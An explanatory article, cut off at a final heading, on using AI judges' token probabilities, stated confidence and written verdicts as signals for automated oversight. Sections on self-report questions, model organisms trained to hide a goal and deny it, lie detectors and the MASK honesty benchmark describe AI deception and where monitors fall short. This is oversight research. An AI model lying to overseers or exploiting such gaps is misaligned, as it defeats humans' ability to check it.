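# Logit Readouts and Stated Answers as Signals for Automated Oversight

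## What are the three ways of reading a model's judgment?

Automated oversight means using AI systems to check the work of AI systems. Most commonly, a developer asks a language model a question about an output, such as "Is this answer correct?" or "Did you lie?", and acts on the reply, for example by releasing the answer, sending it to a person, or feeding the result back into training. The model that assesses the output is the *judge*, and the model whose output or honesty is in question is the *evaluated model*. The same model can play both roles.

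A judge's reply holds more than one signal. Suppose the question was "What is 17 × 24?", the evaluated model answered 418, and the overseer asks a judge whether that is correct. (It isn't; the product is 408.) The overseer can take the reply in three forms, shown here with invented numbers:

| Reading | What the overseer asks for | What comes back | Implied chance that 418 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
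| Yes/no probability | A one-word verdict, with token probabilities | 61% on "Yes", 37% on "No" | 0.62 |
| Stated confidence | A verdict and a number from 0 to 100 | "Yes", 85 | 0.85 |
| Reasoned verdict | Written working, then a verdict | 340 + 68 = 408, so "No" | None stated, just "No" |

An overseer who releases everything scored above 0.5 would miss the error when using the yes/no probability or the stated confidence, but would catch it when using the reasoned verdict. A single multiplication example proves little, and a judge can also reason its way to a wrong verdict.

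### Where the numbers come from

A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a raw score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The *softmax* function turns the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose that, at the token where the verdict is expected, "Yes" has a logit of 4.0, "No" 3.5 and "The" 0.5, and all other tokens have logits too low to matter. The exponentials are about 54.6, 33.1 and 1.65, so the probabilities are 0.61, 0.37 and 0.02. The yes/no probability is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", which is the 0.62 in the table. Programming interfaces usually return the logarithms of these probabilities, here −0.49 for "Yes" and −0.99 for "No", so the overseer has to convert them back.

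The software then picks one token, either at random according to the probabilities or by taking the most likely one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. If it picks "Yes", the output doesn't show that "No" had a 37% probability. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) describes the sampled verdict as a "one-bit degradation" of the distribution behind it.

A stated confidence is also generated text. When the judge writes "85", it picks that number from a distribution over numbers it might have written. One added line in the prompt is enough to get it. A prompt in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), for example, requests a score from 0 to 100 for the judgment, between tags that a program can find. Code can easily misread the score, which refers to the verdict, so "No, 85" means a 15% chance that the answer is right.

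For a reasoned verdict, the judge writes out its working first, then computes the verdict from text that includes that working. The example judge has already written the figure 408 before it answers "Yes" or "No". An overseer can still read a yes/no probability at that point, but it may add little information. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) report in *VERDI* that log-probabilities saturate above 0.999 when a judge writes its output in a structured format (JSON).

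Overseers can't always use logit readouts, because some providers don't return log-probabilities. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, notes that among the large proprietary families, OpenAI's GPT models still return them, Anthropic's Claude models never have, and Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stated confidence and reasoned verdicts require only the model's text.

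### What makes a reading good

A score can be good in several ways, and being good in one doesn't guarantee the others. Here are ten invented answers, half of them correct, with two scores that are each supposed to give the chance of correctness:

| Item | Answer is | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2 | correct | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 3 | correct | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 4 | correct | 0.80 | 0.96 |
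| 5 | correct | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.20 | 0.90 |

*Calibration* is how closely the probabilities match the observed frequencies. Score A is perfectly calibrated because four of the five answers at 0.80 are correct, as is one of the five at 0.20. Score B is very poorly calibrated because it averages 0.945 on a set where half the answers are wrong. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts the items into bins by score and averages the gap between score and accuracy. It is 0 for A and 0.445 for B.

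*AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table has 25 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Score B ranks the correct answer higher in 24 of them, for an AUROC of 0.96. Score A ranks the correct answer higher in 16 pairs and lower in one, and gives both answers the same score in eight, for an AUROC of 0.80.

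A has the better probabilities and B the better ranking. B's fault is easier to repair. With some labelled examples, an overseer can map B's crowded values onto sensible probabilities without changing their order, but no such mapping can recover an order among A's ties. Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. A score of 0.5 on all ten items would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among them. Even so, calibration deserves more attention than it gets. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine recent model families and found calibration results in none.

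For an overseer who raises alarms, the practical measure is *recall at a fixed false positive rate*, which is the share of bad cases caught when the threshold allows only a set share of false alarms. A false alarm here is a correct answer that the overseer flags. With no false alarms allowed, score B catches four of the five wrong answers by flagging everything below 0.94, while score A catches none because its lowest group contains a correct answer. At a false positive rate of one in five, score A catches four wrong answers and score B catches all five.

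AUROC can hide this difference completely. Raise item 6 to 0.995 under score B, so that a wrong answer now tops the list. B's AUROC drops to 0.80, exactly level with A, yet B still catches four of five wrong answers with no false alarms and A still catches none. Gulati and Wunder give the general reason for a closely related measure, the share of errors caught when a person can review only a set fraction of all answers. If π is the proportion of wrong answers, then

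$$\text{average recall over all review budgets} = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)\,\text{AUROC}$$

AUROC therefore gives review budgets around 80% as much weight as an equally wide range around 5%, though hardly anyone can review 80% of answers. In one of their experiments, the judge's yes/no probability and a *probe* (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations) had AUROCs of 0.873 and 0.858, too close to separate. But with 5% of answers under review, the probe caught 40% of the errors and the yes/no probability caught 31%.

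Lie-detection work often limits false alarms to 1%. Measuring a detector's performance at that limit takes far more than ten items, and the result is sensitive to the exact threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, re-ran a published detector that had been reported to catch at least 96% of lies at that limit. After they corrected the code that set the threshold, it caught 73.2%.

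### History: P(True) and confidence in words

Both readings that skip the reasoning go back to 2022 and to models that are now long obsolete. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question, a proposed answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and took the probability on (A), which they called P(True). Given options from existing multiple-choice tests, their 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1. On answers the model had produced itself, P(True) typically sat near 50% until the prompt included worked examples, which improved calibration more than AUROC. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns a raw model into an assistant, left the probabilities looking badly miscalibrated. Dividing all the logits by 2.5 before the softmax largely fixed this on three evaluations.

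Two months earlier, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to write a confidence such as "61%" after each answer to an arithmetic question (*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*). They compared this stated confidence with the log-probability of the word "True" after the answer, and with the probability of the answer itself. The stated confidence had the lowest squared error of the three on questions with several right answers (22.0, against 33.7 and 37.4), but the highest on multiplication and division (15.5, against 11.7 and 10.4).

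Lin and colleagues also explained why the probability of an answer is a poor measure of the model's confidence in it. A claim with many paraphrases spreads its probability over all of them, so each wording looks unlikely even when the model is sure of the claim. A yes/no question avoids this because its answer is a single token. Comparisons of "token" and "stated" confidence still often use the answer's own tokens, and the result then depends heavily on the surrounding prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer. The average AUROC of the token score was 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both cases, which is better than the token score after the bare question but worse than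 it after the original prompt.

### Judging others and answering for oneself

Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that "Is this answer correct?" is a question about the world, even when the model being asked wrote the answer. For oversight, it also matters whether the model has any reason to mislead.

A judge assessing another model's output may lack relevant information or be biased, but usually nothing in its training or prompt favours a wrong verdict. Its mistakes are measurement errors, which an overseer with labelled examples can estimate and often correct for.

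An overseer may also question a model about itself, asking whether it followed the instructions, has a goal it hasn't disclosed, or lied. Whatever led the model to deceive can then also shape its answer. In tests by Cooney and colleagues, half of the prompts that induce lying also tell the model to keep up the lie when challenged. The same readings can be used for these questions with little change. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses a "self-report logit", which is the log-probability of the admitting reply minus that of the denying reply after a question like "Did you respond truthfully?" Evidence that such a number works for an ordinary judge doesn't establish whether it is informative when the model has a reason to deny.

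### Truth, statement and belief

A reading can be evidence of what is true, of what the model would say, or of what the model internally represents. These are easy to confuse because they agree when the model is knowledgeable and honest.

The yes/no probability is nearly perfect evidence of the model's next word after that prompt, because the software picks the word from the same distribution that the overseer reads. It is evidence of the truth only to the extent that the model knows the answer and says what it knows. It may be no evidence at all of the model's internal state. If developers train a model to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having one, the model might put 99% on "No" when the overseer asks about the goal. The overseer would then have learned, very precisely, only what the model would say. Hollinsworth and colleagues test such a case with a pair of *model organisms*, models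 that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. Both deny having the same hidden goal, but only one has it and is lying. Without the written reasoning, their transcripts have the same structure.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures the gaps separately. It first puts a model under pressure to make a false statement about a fact, then asks about the same fact several times in neutral wording and treats a consistent answer as the model's belief. It compares that belief with the truth to measure accuracy, and the statement with the belief to detect lying. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions, which a test of correctness alone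 would miss. A lie can even be true, if the model is wrong about the fact and asserts the opposite of what it believes.

It isn't always clear that a model has beliefs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers lack insight into what a model assesses as true. Hollinsworth and colleagues use three working criteria. They count a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it once an incentive to say otherwise is gone, or if the model could not have done well in training without absorbing it. Many test models meet none of these criteria. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green might have come to believe it, or might have learned the sentence as a reflex, and in neither case is it lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms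 and found limited evidence that they hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. A lie detector that fails on one of these models may fail because the model isn't lying.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) offer more encouraging evidence in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases per domain. The domains were kidney-disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf and the forecasting of social-science experiments. For the most capable models, a single number inferred for each case, interpreted as a degree of belief, explained roughly 60 to 90% of the variance in held-out responses. Stated probabilities were fairly good measures of that number. But Smolin and Wilder infer the number from the models' outputs, so a model that lied consistently across all 16 prompts would look just as coherent. The tasks also gave the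 models no particular reason to mislead.

Checking a signal against known answers doesn't settle which of these things it tracks. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that, because correctness and the judge's belief usually agree, training their probe on correctness labels can't determine which of the two it detects. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about training in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose the feedback is flawless during training, but the evaluator would err on some cases outside it, and the training method doesn't favor any one of several equally capable models. Then the method may produce a model that reports what the evaluator would conclude instead of what the model believes. In their example, a model learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's verdicts, all of them right. Predicting correctness and predicting the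 engineer's verdicts fit that training data equally well, and they give different answers only on code whose flaws the engineer would miss.

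## How is a verdict computed from token probabilities?

In the multiplication example, computing the yes/no probability took a single division. With a real judge, the overseer must first decide where in the reply the verdict falls and which tokens count as a yes or a no, and both choices can change the probability.

### From tokens to a yes/no probability

The overseer needs the token probabilities at the position of the verdict, and the surest way to fix that position is to write the start of the judge's reply. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) did this with the open models they tested. They began the reply with words such as "Rating A:" and read the probabilities for the next token.

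A cue at the end of the question can do the same job. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, asked 15 models whether insurance policies covered 138 described losses. They closed the question with "Final answer is:", because in trials this wording usually made the first token a verdict. (Replies that open with something else are a problem of their own.)

If the judge writes an explanation first, the overseer can't know in advance which token will hold the verdict. Wang and colleagues first looked for the format they had requested. If they didn't find it, they used the last position where the possible verdicts together held more than half the probability. If there was no such position, they recorded the lowest rating, so a formatting failure counted as a bad answer.

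The overseer next has to add up the probabilities of each answer's different spellings, since "Yes", "yes", "YES" and "Yes" with a space in front are usually four different tokens. Matching only the first letters risks counting unrelated words. Gulati and Wunder found 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 that such a rule would accept as "No", including "not" and "November". In their tests the mistake was harmless. AUROC differed by at most 0.0011 between loose and exact matching, presumably because a judge asked for a verdict puts almost no probability on "November".

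Write *q(v)* for the probability of token *v* at the verdict position, *Y* for the set of yes spellings and *N* for the set of no spellings. Then

$$P_{\text{yes}} = \frac{\sum_{v \in Y} q(v)}{\sum_{v \in Y} q(v) + \sum_{v \in N} q(v)}$$

Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.50 to "Yes", 0.10 to "yes", 0.20 to "No" and the remaining 0.20 to everything else. The two spellings of yes add up to 0.60, so the probability of yes among the yes and no answers is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. An overseer who left out "yes" would get 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71.

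The same two sums give two other scores. One is their difference, 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. The other is the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), here ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10. When each verdict has only one spelling, the log-odds equal the difference between the two logits, which was 4.0 − 3.5 = 0.5 in the multiplication example.

Log-odds also spread out the values near 0 and 1. The probabilities 0.99 and 0.999 look nearly identical, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9. Judges' probabilities are often in this range. In Gulati and Wunder's six experiments, between 68% and 96% of the yes/no probabilities were at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. Many were exactly equal. Qwen2.5 7B produced only 137 different values when it judged its own answers to 1,319 grade-school math problems. Even so, the ordering of the probabilities within each verdict was informative. The one-word verdicts had an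 AUROC of only 0.582, compared with the 0.873 already mentioned for the yes/no probabilities. An overseer who rounds the probabilities to two decimals loses some of that ordering.

A score of 0.75 does not by itself mean that the verdict has a 75% chance of being right. In an example from OpenAI's programming guide *Using logprobs* (2023), a model reads a short article about Ada Lovelace and answers "True" or "False" to whether the article contains enough information to answer a given question. The article only partly covers two of the questions, yet the model put 99.1% on "False" for one and 99.6% on "True" for the other. The guide concludes that the percentage measures the model's certainty in its classification, not whether the classification is correct.

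### What normalizing hides

Dividing by the combined probability of yes and no discards the *residual*, the probability on all other tokens. These three invented judges have the same yes/no probability:

| Yes spellings | No spellings | Residual | Yes/no probability | Difference | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
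| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 1.10 |

The third judge would almost certainly have written something other than the two verdict tokens, perhaps a refusal, "Partly", or the first word of an explanation. The overseer still gets a score of 0.75, computed from only 4% of the distribution. Log-odds don't reveal the problem either, because they depend only on the ratio of the two verdict probabilities.

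It's safer to keep the yes/no probability and record the residual next to it than to use the difference between the two verdict probabilities. Purushothama and colleagues used the difference for their main analysis, and it does shrink as the residual grows. But a difference of 0.02 could come from a judge that gives the verdicts 0.51 and 0.49 or from one that was unlikely to give a verdict.

The size of the residual depends on the model and the prompt. The smallest Llama model that Purushothama and colleagues tested, a 1-billion-parameter model without instruction training, gave "covered" more probability than "not covered" in all 138 scenarios. But it never gave "covered" more than 29%, so at least 42% of the probability always lay on neither verdict. Gulati and Wunder, by contrast, used instruction-trained models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. In four of their six experiments, the 20 most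 likely tokens included a verdict token for every answer. In the worst experiment, both verdicts were missing from the top 20 for 7 of 4,883 answers. With judges like these, the residual is mostly a check that the prompt works, but with a base model or an awkward question it can be a reason to ignore the score.

Gulati and Wunder gave the seven missing cases a neutral 0.5. That's harmless for so few, but if it happened often, many unanswered questions would land in the middle of the ranking and look like close calls.

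### Ratings and the expected score

The method extends from yes and no to a rating scale. The overseer reads the probability of each rating and takes the average, weighted by those probabilities. If *p(s)* is the probability of rating *s*, normalized over the allowed ratings, the *expected score* is

$$E = \sum_s s \, p(s)$$

Suppose a judge rates two answers from 1 to 5:

| | Rating 3 | Rating 4 | Rating 5 | Most likely rating | Expected score |
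|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Second answer | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.9 |

An overseer who sees only the written ratings has a tie. The expected score favors the first answer.

This calculation came into use for language-model judges with *G-Eval* (2023), a method for grading summaries and other generated text. Hsiao writes that it was adopted because judges' written ratings cluster on a few whole numbers, which weakens their rank correlation with human ratings, and averaging over the probabilities produces a finer scale.

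Wang and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of the expected score with the most likely rating. Their judges were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained specifically for evaluation. The test items came from RewardBench (2,985 pairs of responses, each with a known preferred one) and MT-Bench (1,132 pairs on which the human raters were unanimous). Each judge rated responses one at a time from 1 to 9, rated two together, and named the better of two. In the two paired formats, the judge saw the responses in both orders, and Wang and colleagues combined the results. Every judge completed each format with and without writing a short explanation before the verdict.

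The average over the distribution was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons, counting the four categories of RewardBench separately. When the judges rated responses one at a time without an explanation, using the average raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama.

Ties account for nearly all of that gain. A tie earned half a point, the same as a coin flip. Llama's most likely ratings tied on 35% of the pairs, and on those pairs the expected score picked the preferred response 69% of the time. The extra accuracy from breaking the ties is therefore

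$$0.35 \times (0.69 - 0.50) \approx 0.067$$

or 6.7 of the 7.1 points. The same sum for GPT-4o gives 3.7 of its 4.0 points. Where the written ratings did differ, the two methods were about equally accurate. So the expected score helps an overseer who has to rank or compare many outputs. It does much less for one who only wants to know whether a response got a 2 or an 8.

A finer scale didn't reduce ties in the written ratings. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 20% of pairs, up from 17% on the coarser scale, and their accuracy fell to 81.7%. This is likely because judges mostly use the same few numbers, even when the scale has many more.

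In one exception to the general result, Prometheus chose the better response on MT-Bench without giving an explanation, and was right 43.0% of the time by its most likely verdict and 33.4% by the average. Both figures are worse than guessing. Averaging recovers whatever preference the judge has, and here the judge tended to prefer the worse response.

Wang and colleagues found that having the judge write an explanation before its verdict narrowed the distribution over ratings in every format they measured, for both GPT-4o and Llama. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation for GPT-4o rating single responses averaged 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Once the judge has written one argument, its verdict depends on that argument, and the probabilities no longer reflect the chance that it would have argued differently. The expected score is then close to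 the written rating. Accordingly, dropping the explanation raised the accuracy of the expected score by 6.5 points on average across the four judges, and that of the written rating by only 1.4.

These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and three of the four are small. The labels record the response people preferred, which isn't always the correct one. Hsiao finds that stated confidence is the more reliable signal on newer GPT models.

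### Does the rest of the distribution matter?

Different distributions can have the same expected score. On a scale from 1 to 3, a judge split evenly between 1 and 3 and a judge certain of 2 both have an expected score of 2. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue for keeping the whole distribution, and proves that the problem arises only with three or more options. With two, the expected score determines the distribution, so a yes/no probability loses nothing except the residual.

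The evidence so far suggests that the lost detail is worth little. JudgeMoE is a small trained model that combines the ratings of six open judges, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues varied its inputs and measured the rank correlation between its ratings and human ratings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). They tested it on summaries, dialogue, reasoning, helpfulness and translation, using two rating scales for each.

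| What the combining model sees | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Most likely ratings | 0.263 |
| Expected scores | 0.310 |
| Both | 0.367 |
| Both, plus summaries of the probabilities such as entropy | 0.378 |

Adding the expected score to the most likely rating gave a gain of 0.104. The further summaries added 0.011, which could easily be chance (one-sided p = 0.08). An overseer who stores the written rating and the expected score probably has most of the useful information in the distribution, at least for small judges like these.

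No single rating scale works best for every judge and dataset. Liu and colleagues tried five scales, from 1–3 up to 1–100, on 30 combinations of judge and dataset, and each scale was best for at least one combination. An overseer with labelled examples should therefore test a few. Long scales can also make the token probabilities ambiguous. Some vocabularies split "10" into "1" and "0", so on a 1–10 scale the probability on "1" mixes the worst rating with the best.

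### Where developers use these scores

AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard for chat models, uses the two-option version. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's response with a reference response and marks the better one with a single token. Instead of counting wins, the leaderboard averages, across 805 instructions, the probability that the judge prefers the model's response. A probability of 0.55 therefore adds 0.55 to the model's total, where a count of wins would add 1.

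Developers also train on these numbers. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), Lee, Phatale and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of responses and trained a *reward model*, which scores responses during reinforcement learning, on the resulting probabilities. To see what the probability adds, let *d* be the gap between the reward model's scores for two responses, *t* the judge's probability that the first is better, and σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*d*) the reward model's own probability. Training minimizes

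$$-\,t \log \sigma(d) - (1-t)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr)$$

which is smallest when σ(*d*) = *t*. If the judge's probability is 0.75, training pulls the gap towards 1.10, the log-odds from the earlier example. If the developer keeps only the verdict and sets *t* = 1, a larger gap always lowers the loss, and the reward model learns to treat a mild preference as an overwhelming one.

Lee and colleagues also tried a variant without a reward model. The judge rates each response from 1 to 10, and the rescaled expected score serves directly as the reward.

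### Who can get the log-probabilities?

Anyone who runs an open-weight judge can read the full distribution, as can a lab that uses its own model as the judge. Customers of a commercial interface depend on what the provider returns. Hsiao lists the position for models released up to March 2026:

| Model | Returns log-probabilities? | Most alternatives shown per position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes | 20 |
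| o1, GPT-5 | No | – |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Depends on the configuration | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | – |
| All Claude models | No | – |

The list puts Google's withdrawal at Gemini 3.0 Pro, in November 2025, one release earlier than the main text of Hsiao's paper does.

For OpenAI's models, access to token log probabilities appears to depend on whether reasoning is enabled. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", although one of them got some values from GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, the supported parameters can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. Access has changed between releases, so an overseer should test the exact model and settings before relying on log probabilities.

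A low cap on the number of listed tokens can also make the score less precise. Gulati and Wunder recomputed their scores from only the 20 most likely tokens, and AUROC changed by less than 0.0001. They didn't test a cap of five, which the spellings of a single answer can fill. Suppose the five listed tokens are four spellings of "Yes", with a combined probability of 0.990, and "The", at 0.002. The unlisted tokens, including every spelling of "No", share the remaining 0.008, so the yes/no probability is between 0.992 and 1. That's precise enough to accept the verdict, but not to rank this answer among hundreds of others that also score close to 1. On a scale from 1 to 10, a cap of five always omits at least half the ratings.

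Without log-probabilities, an overseer can ask the same question many times and count the verdicts. *G-Eval* drew 20 samples per rating from GPT-4, whose interface didn't return log-probabilities at the time. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.10 for 20 samples when the true probability is 0.75. It is least useful near 0 and 1, where most yes/no probabilities lie. A judge with a true probability of 0.98 says "Yes" all 20 times in 67% of runs, and a judge at 0.999 does so in 98% of runs, so the two usually look the same. Sampling has an advantage over a single readout if the judge reasons afresh each time, because the count then also reflects how often different lines of reasoning lead to different verdicts.

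## Does the first token match the answer the model would write?

A chat model asked to choose between two responses may open its reply with "Let me compare them", "Sure" or a refusal, and give its verdict later or not at all. An overseer can still take whichever of the two verdict tokens is more likely at the first position, but this is a *forced read*, because the model would have written neither token there.

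Suppose a judge must say whether response X or response Y is better, and its probabilities for the first token are 0.95 for "Let", 0.008 for "X" and 0.002 for "Y". The normalized score for "X" is 0.80, although "X" and "Y" together have only 1% of the probability. If the overseer swaps the two responses and the probabilities stay the same, choosing the more probable label gives "X" again, which now refers to the other response. Had the judge written out its comparison, it might have preferred the same response both times.

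The first token can be a habit that has little to do with the answer. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, studied replies to math problems, which typically open with "First", "Let" or "To". On grade-school problems, Qwen2.5 7B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.653 and its twentieth most likely 0.000013. When Kim and No made the model start with the twentieth, it still solved 85.4% of the problems, compared with 87.7% when it started with the most likely. Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers made the most likely token even more probable. A judge trained this way may well open with "Let" on any question that calls for working, whichever verdict it reaches.

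### Early evidence from multiple-choice tests

Two studies from 2024 measured the mismatch on multiple-choice questions, using chat models that are now obsolete. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most likely option letter at the first position with the option given in the written reply. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, the two differed on 51.4% of questions for the smallest Llama 2 model, 13.2% for the largest and 9.0% for Mixtral. On survey questions about public issues, the mismatch reached 66.2%, partly because the smallest Llama 2 often refused to give an opinion in its written reply, and a readout limited to the option letters can record an opinion anyway.

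A strict instruction to start with a single letter lowered the mismatch for five of the six models but didn't eliminate it. Showing the models a sample reply often made it worse. When the sample ended in "Answer: C", the first-token reading of the largest Llama 2 was C about 85% of the time, up from 32% under the strict instruction, while its written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

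Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, then shuffled the options, swapped words and added typos to test whether the first token or the written answer is more stable under changes that shouldn't matter. The written answers were clearly more stable for Gemma 7B and two Llama 2 models, whose two readings disagreed on 35% to 57% of questions. For Mistral 7B, whose readings disagreed on only 10.2%, the two were about equally stable. The accuracy gap was also larger for Gemma than for Mistral. Gemma scored 50.8% on MMLU by its written answers and 30.2% by its first tokens, while Mistral scored 53.6% and 53.2%.

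Gemma usually began its replies with "Answer:", so Wang, Hu and colleagues also tried reading its third token, which helped only slightly. For the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, the written answers were less biased towards particular options than the first-token readings, even after those readings were statistically corrected for that bias. Wang, Hu and colleagues recommend checking the written answers whenever the mismatch rate is unknown.

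### What a forced read measures in a judge

*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) makes this comparison for models acting as judges. It tests five open models: Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The pairs they judged came from JudgeBench (620 pairs of responses to technical questions that invite step-by-step work) and LLMBar (419 short instruction-following comparisons).

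Villuri and colleagues gave the judges each pair in both orders, with a prompt ending "Answer with exactly one character". They took a forced read at the first token position. They also let the judge write up to 500 tokens, raising the limit to 1,500 if no verdict appeared, and extracted the verdict from the text. They switched off Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode, so it can't explain replies that don't start with a verdict.

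Their *compliance rate* is the share of pairs on which the judge's most likely first token was a verdict in both orders of the two responses. This is stricter than checking for a verdict among the 20 most likely tokens, because a token can make that list even if its probability is tiny. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs on which the verdict reverses when the responses swap places. In the last column below, the verdict comes from the first token if that token is a verdict, and from the written text otherwise.

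| Judge | Benchmark | Verdict tokens | Compliance | Flip rate, forced read | Flip rate, text where needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | LLMBar | X/Y | 100% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 99.8% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | JudgeBench | X/Y | 97.1% | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 88.5% | 65.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | JudgeBench | 1/2 | 67.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% |
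| Qwen3 1.7B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 66.3% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | JudgeBench | A/B | 66.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 50.6% | 73.1% | 51.1% |

Compliance is hard to predict. With the labels X/Y, Qwen3 8B complied on every LLMBar pair but on only half the JudgeBench pairs. Changing the labels to 1/2 raised its JudgeBench compliance by 17 points. The middle-sized Qwen3 complied more often than both the smaller and the larger one. High compliance also doesn't make a judge consistent, since Llama almost always complied but reversed its verdict on 58% of pairs.

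Villuri and colleagues pooled 924 non-compliant pairs, all from Qwen3 judges on JudgeBench. The forced read flipped on 89.7% of them and the written verdict on 47.5%. Exactly one of the two flipped on 420 pairs, and in 405 of those it was the forced read.

When two responses swap slots, the verdict flips exactly when the judge picks the same slot both times. The forced read therefore picked the same slot both times on 829 of these pairs (89.7%), and in all but two of them it picked the first. Position may not be the only cause. The first slot seems always to have been labelled X, A or 1, so a general bias towards those characters would produce the same result. "A" is also an ordinary English word, and "1" can start a numbered list.

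### Why this misleads an auditor more than a user

The choice of reading had little effect on accuracy in most of the ten conditions that Villuri and colleagues tested. Measured against the benchmarks' labels, the two readings were equally accurate in four conditions and differed by more than a point in only three, with a largest difference of 6.7 points.

When the forced read picks the first slot in both orders of a pair, it is right once and wrong once, so its accuracy on that pair is 50% and its verdict always flips. A judge that tossed a fresh coin for each order would also be right half the time, but it would flip on only half the pairs. On the non-compliant pairs, the written verdicts were similar to coin tosses, with accuracy near chance and a flip rate of 47.5%. Switching from the written verdict to the forced read therefore nearly doubles the flips while losing few correct verdicts.

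A developer who uses the judge to compare two models gets much the same result from either reading if every pair is shown in both orders. Showing each pair only once, always with the same model first, removes that protection. That model then wins every pair where the forced read would pick the first response in either order.

The measured flip rate, which is how often the order alone decides the verdict, depends heavily on how the verdict is read. For Qwen3 8B with the labels X and Y, the forced read gives 73%, and reading the text where needed gives 51%. An auditor who sees only the higher figure might reject the judge, or correct for a position bias much larger than the one in its written verdicts. The forced read overstated the flip rate in all five conditions with enough non-compliant pairs to measure the error, so for these judges it gives an upper bound.

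Villuri and colleagues found no published position-bias figure that came from a forced read, although software that can produce one is in common use. Some evaluation tools compare only the probabilities of the permitted answers. Others use *constrained decoding*, which blocks every token that would break the required format. If the format starts with the verdict, the output always looks valid, even when the judge would otherwise have written something else.

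### When the text contradicts the first letter

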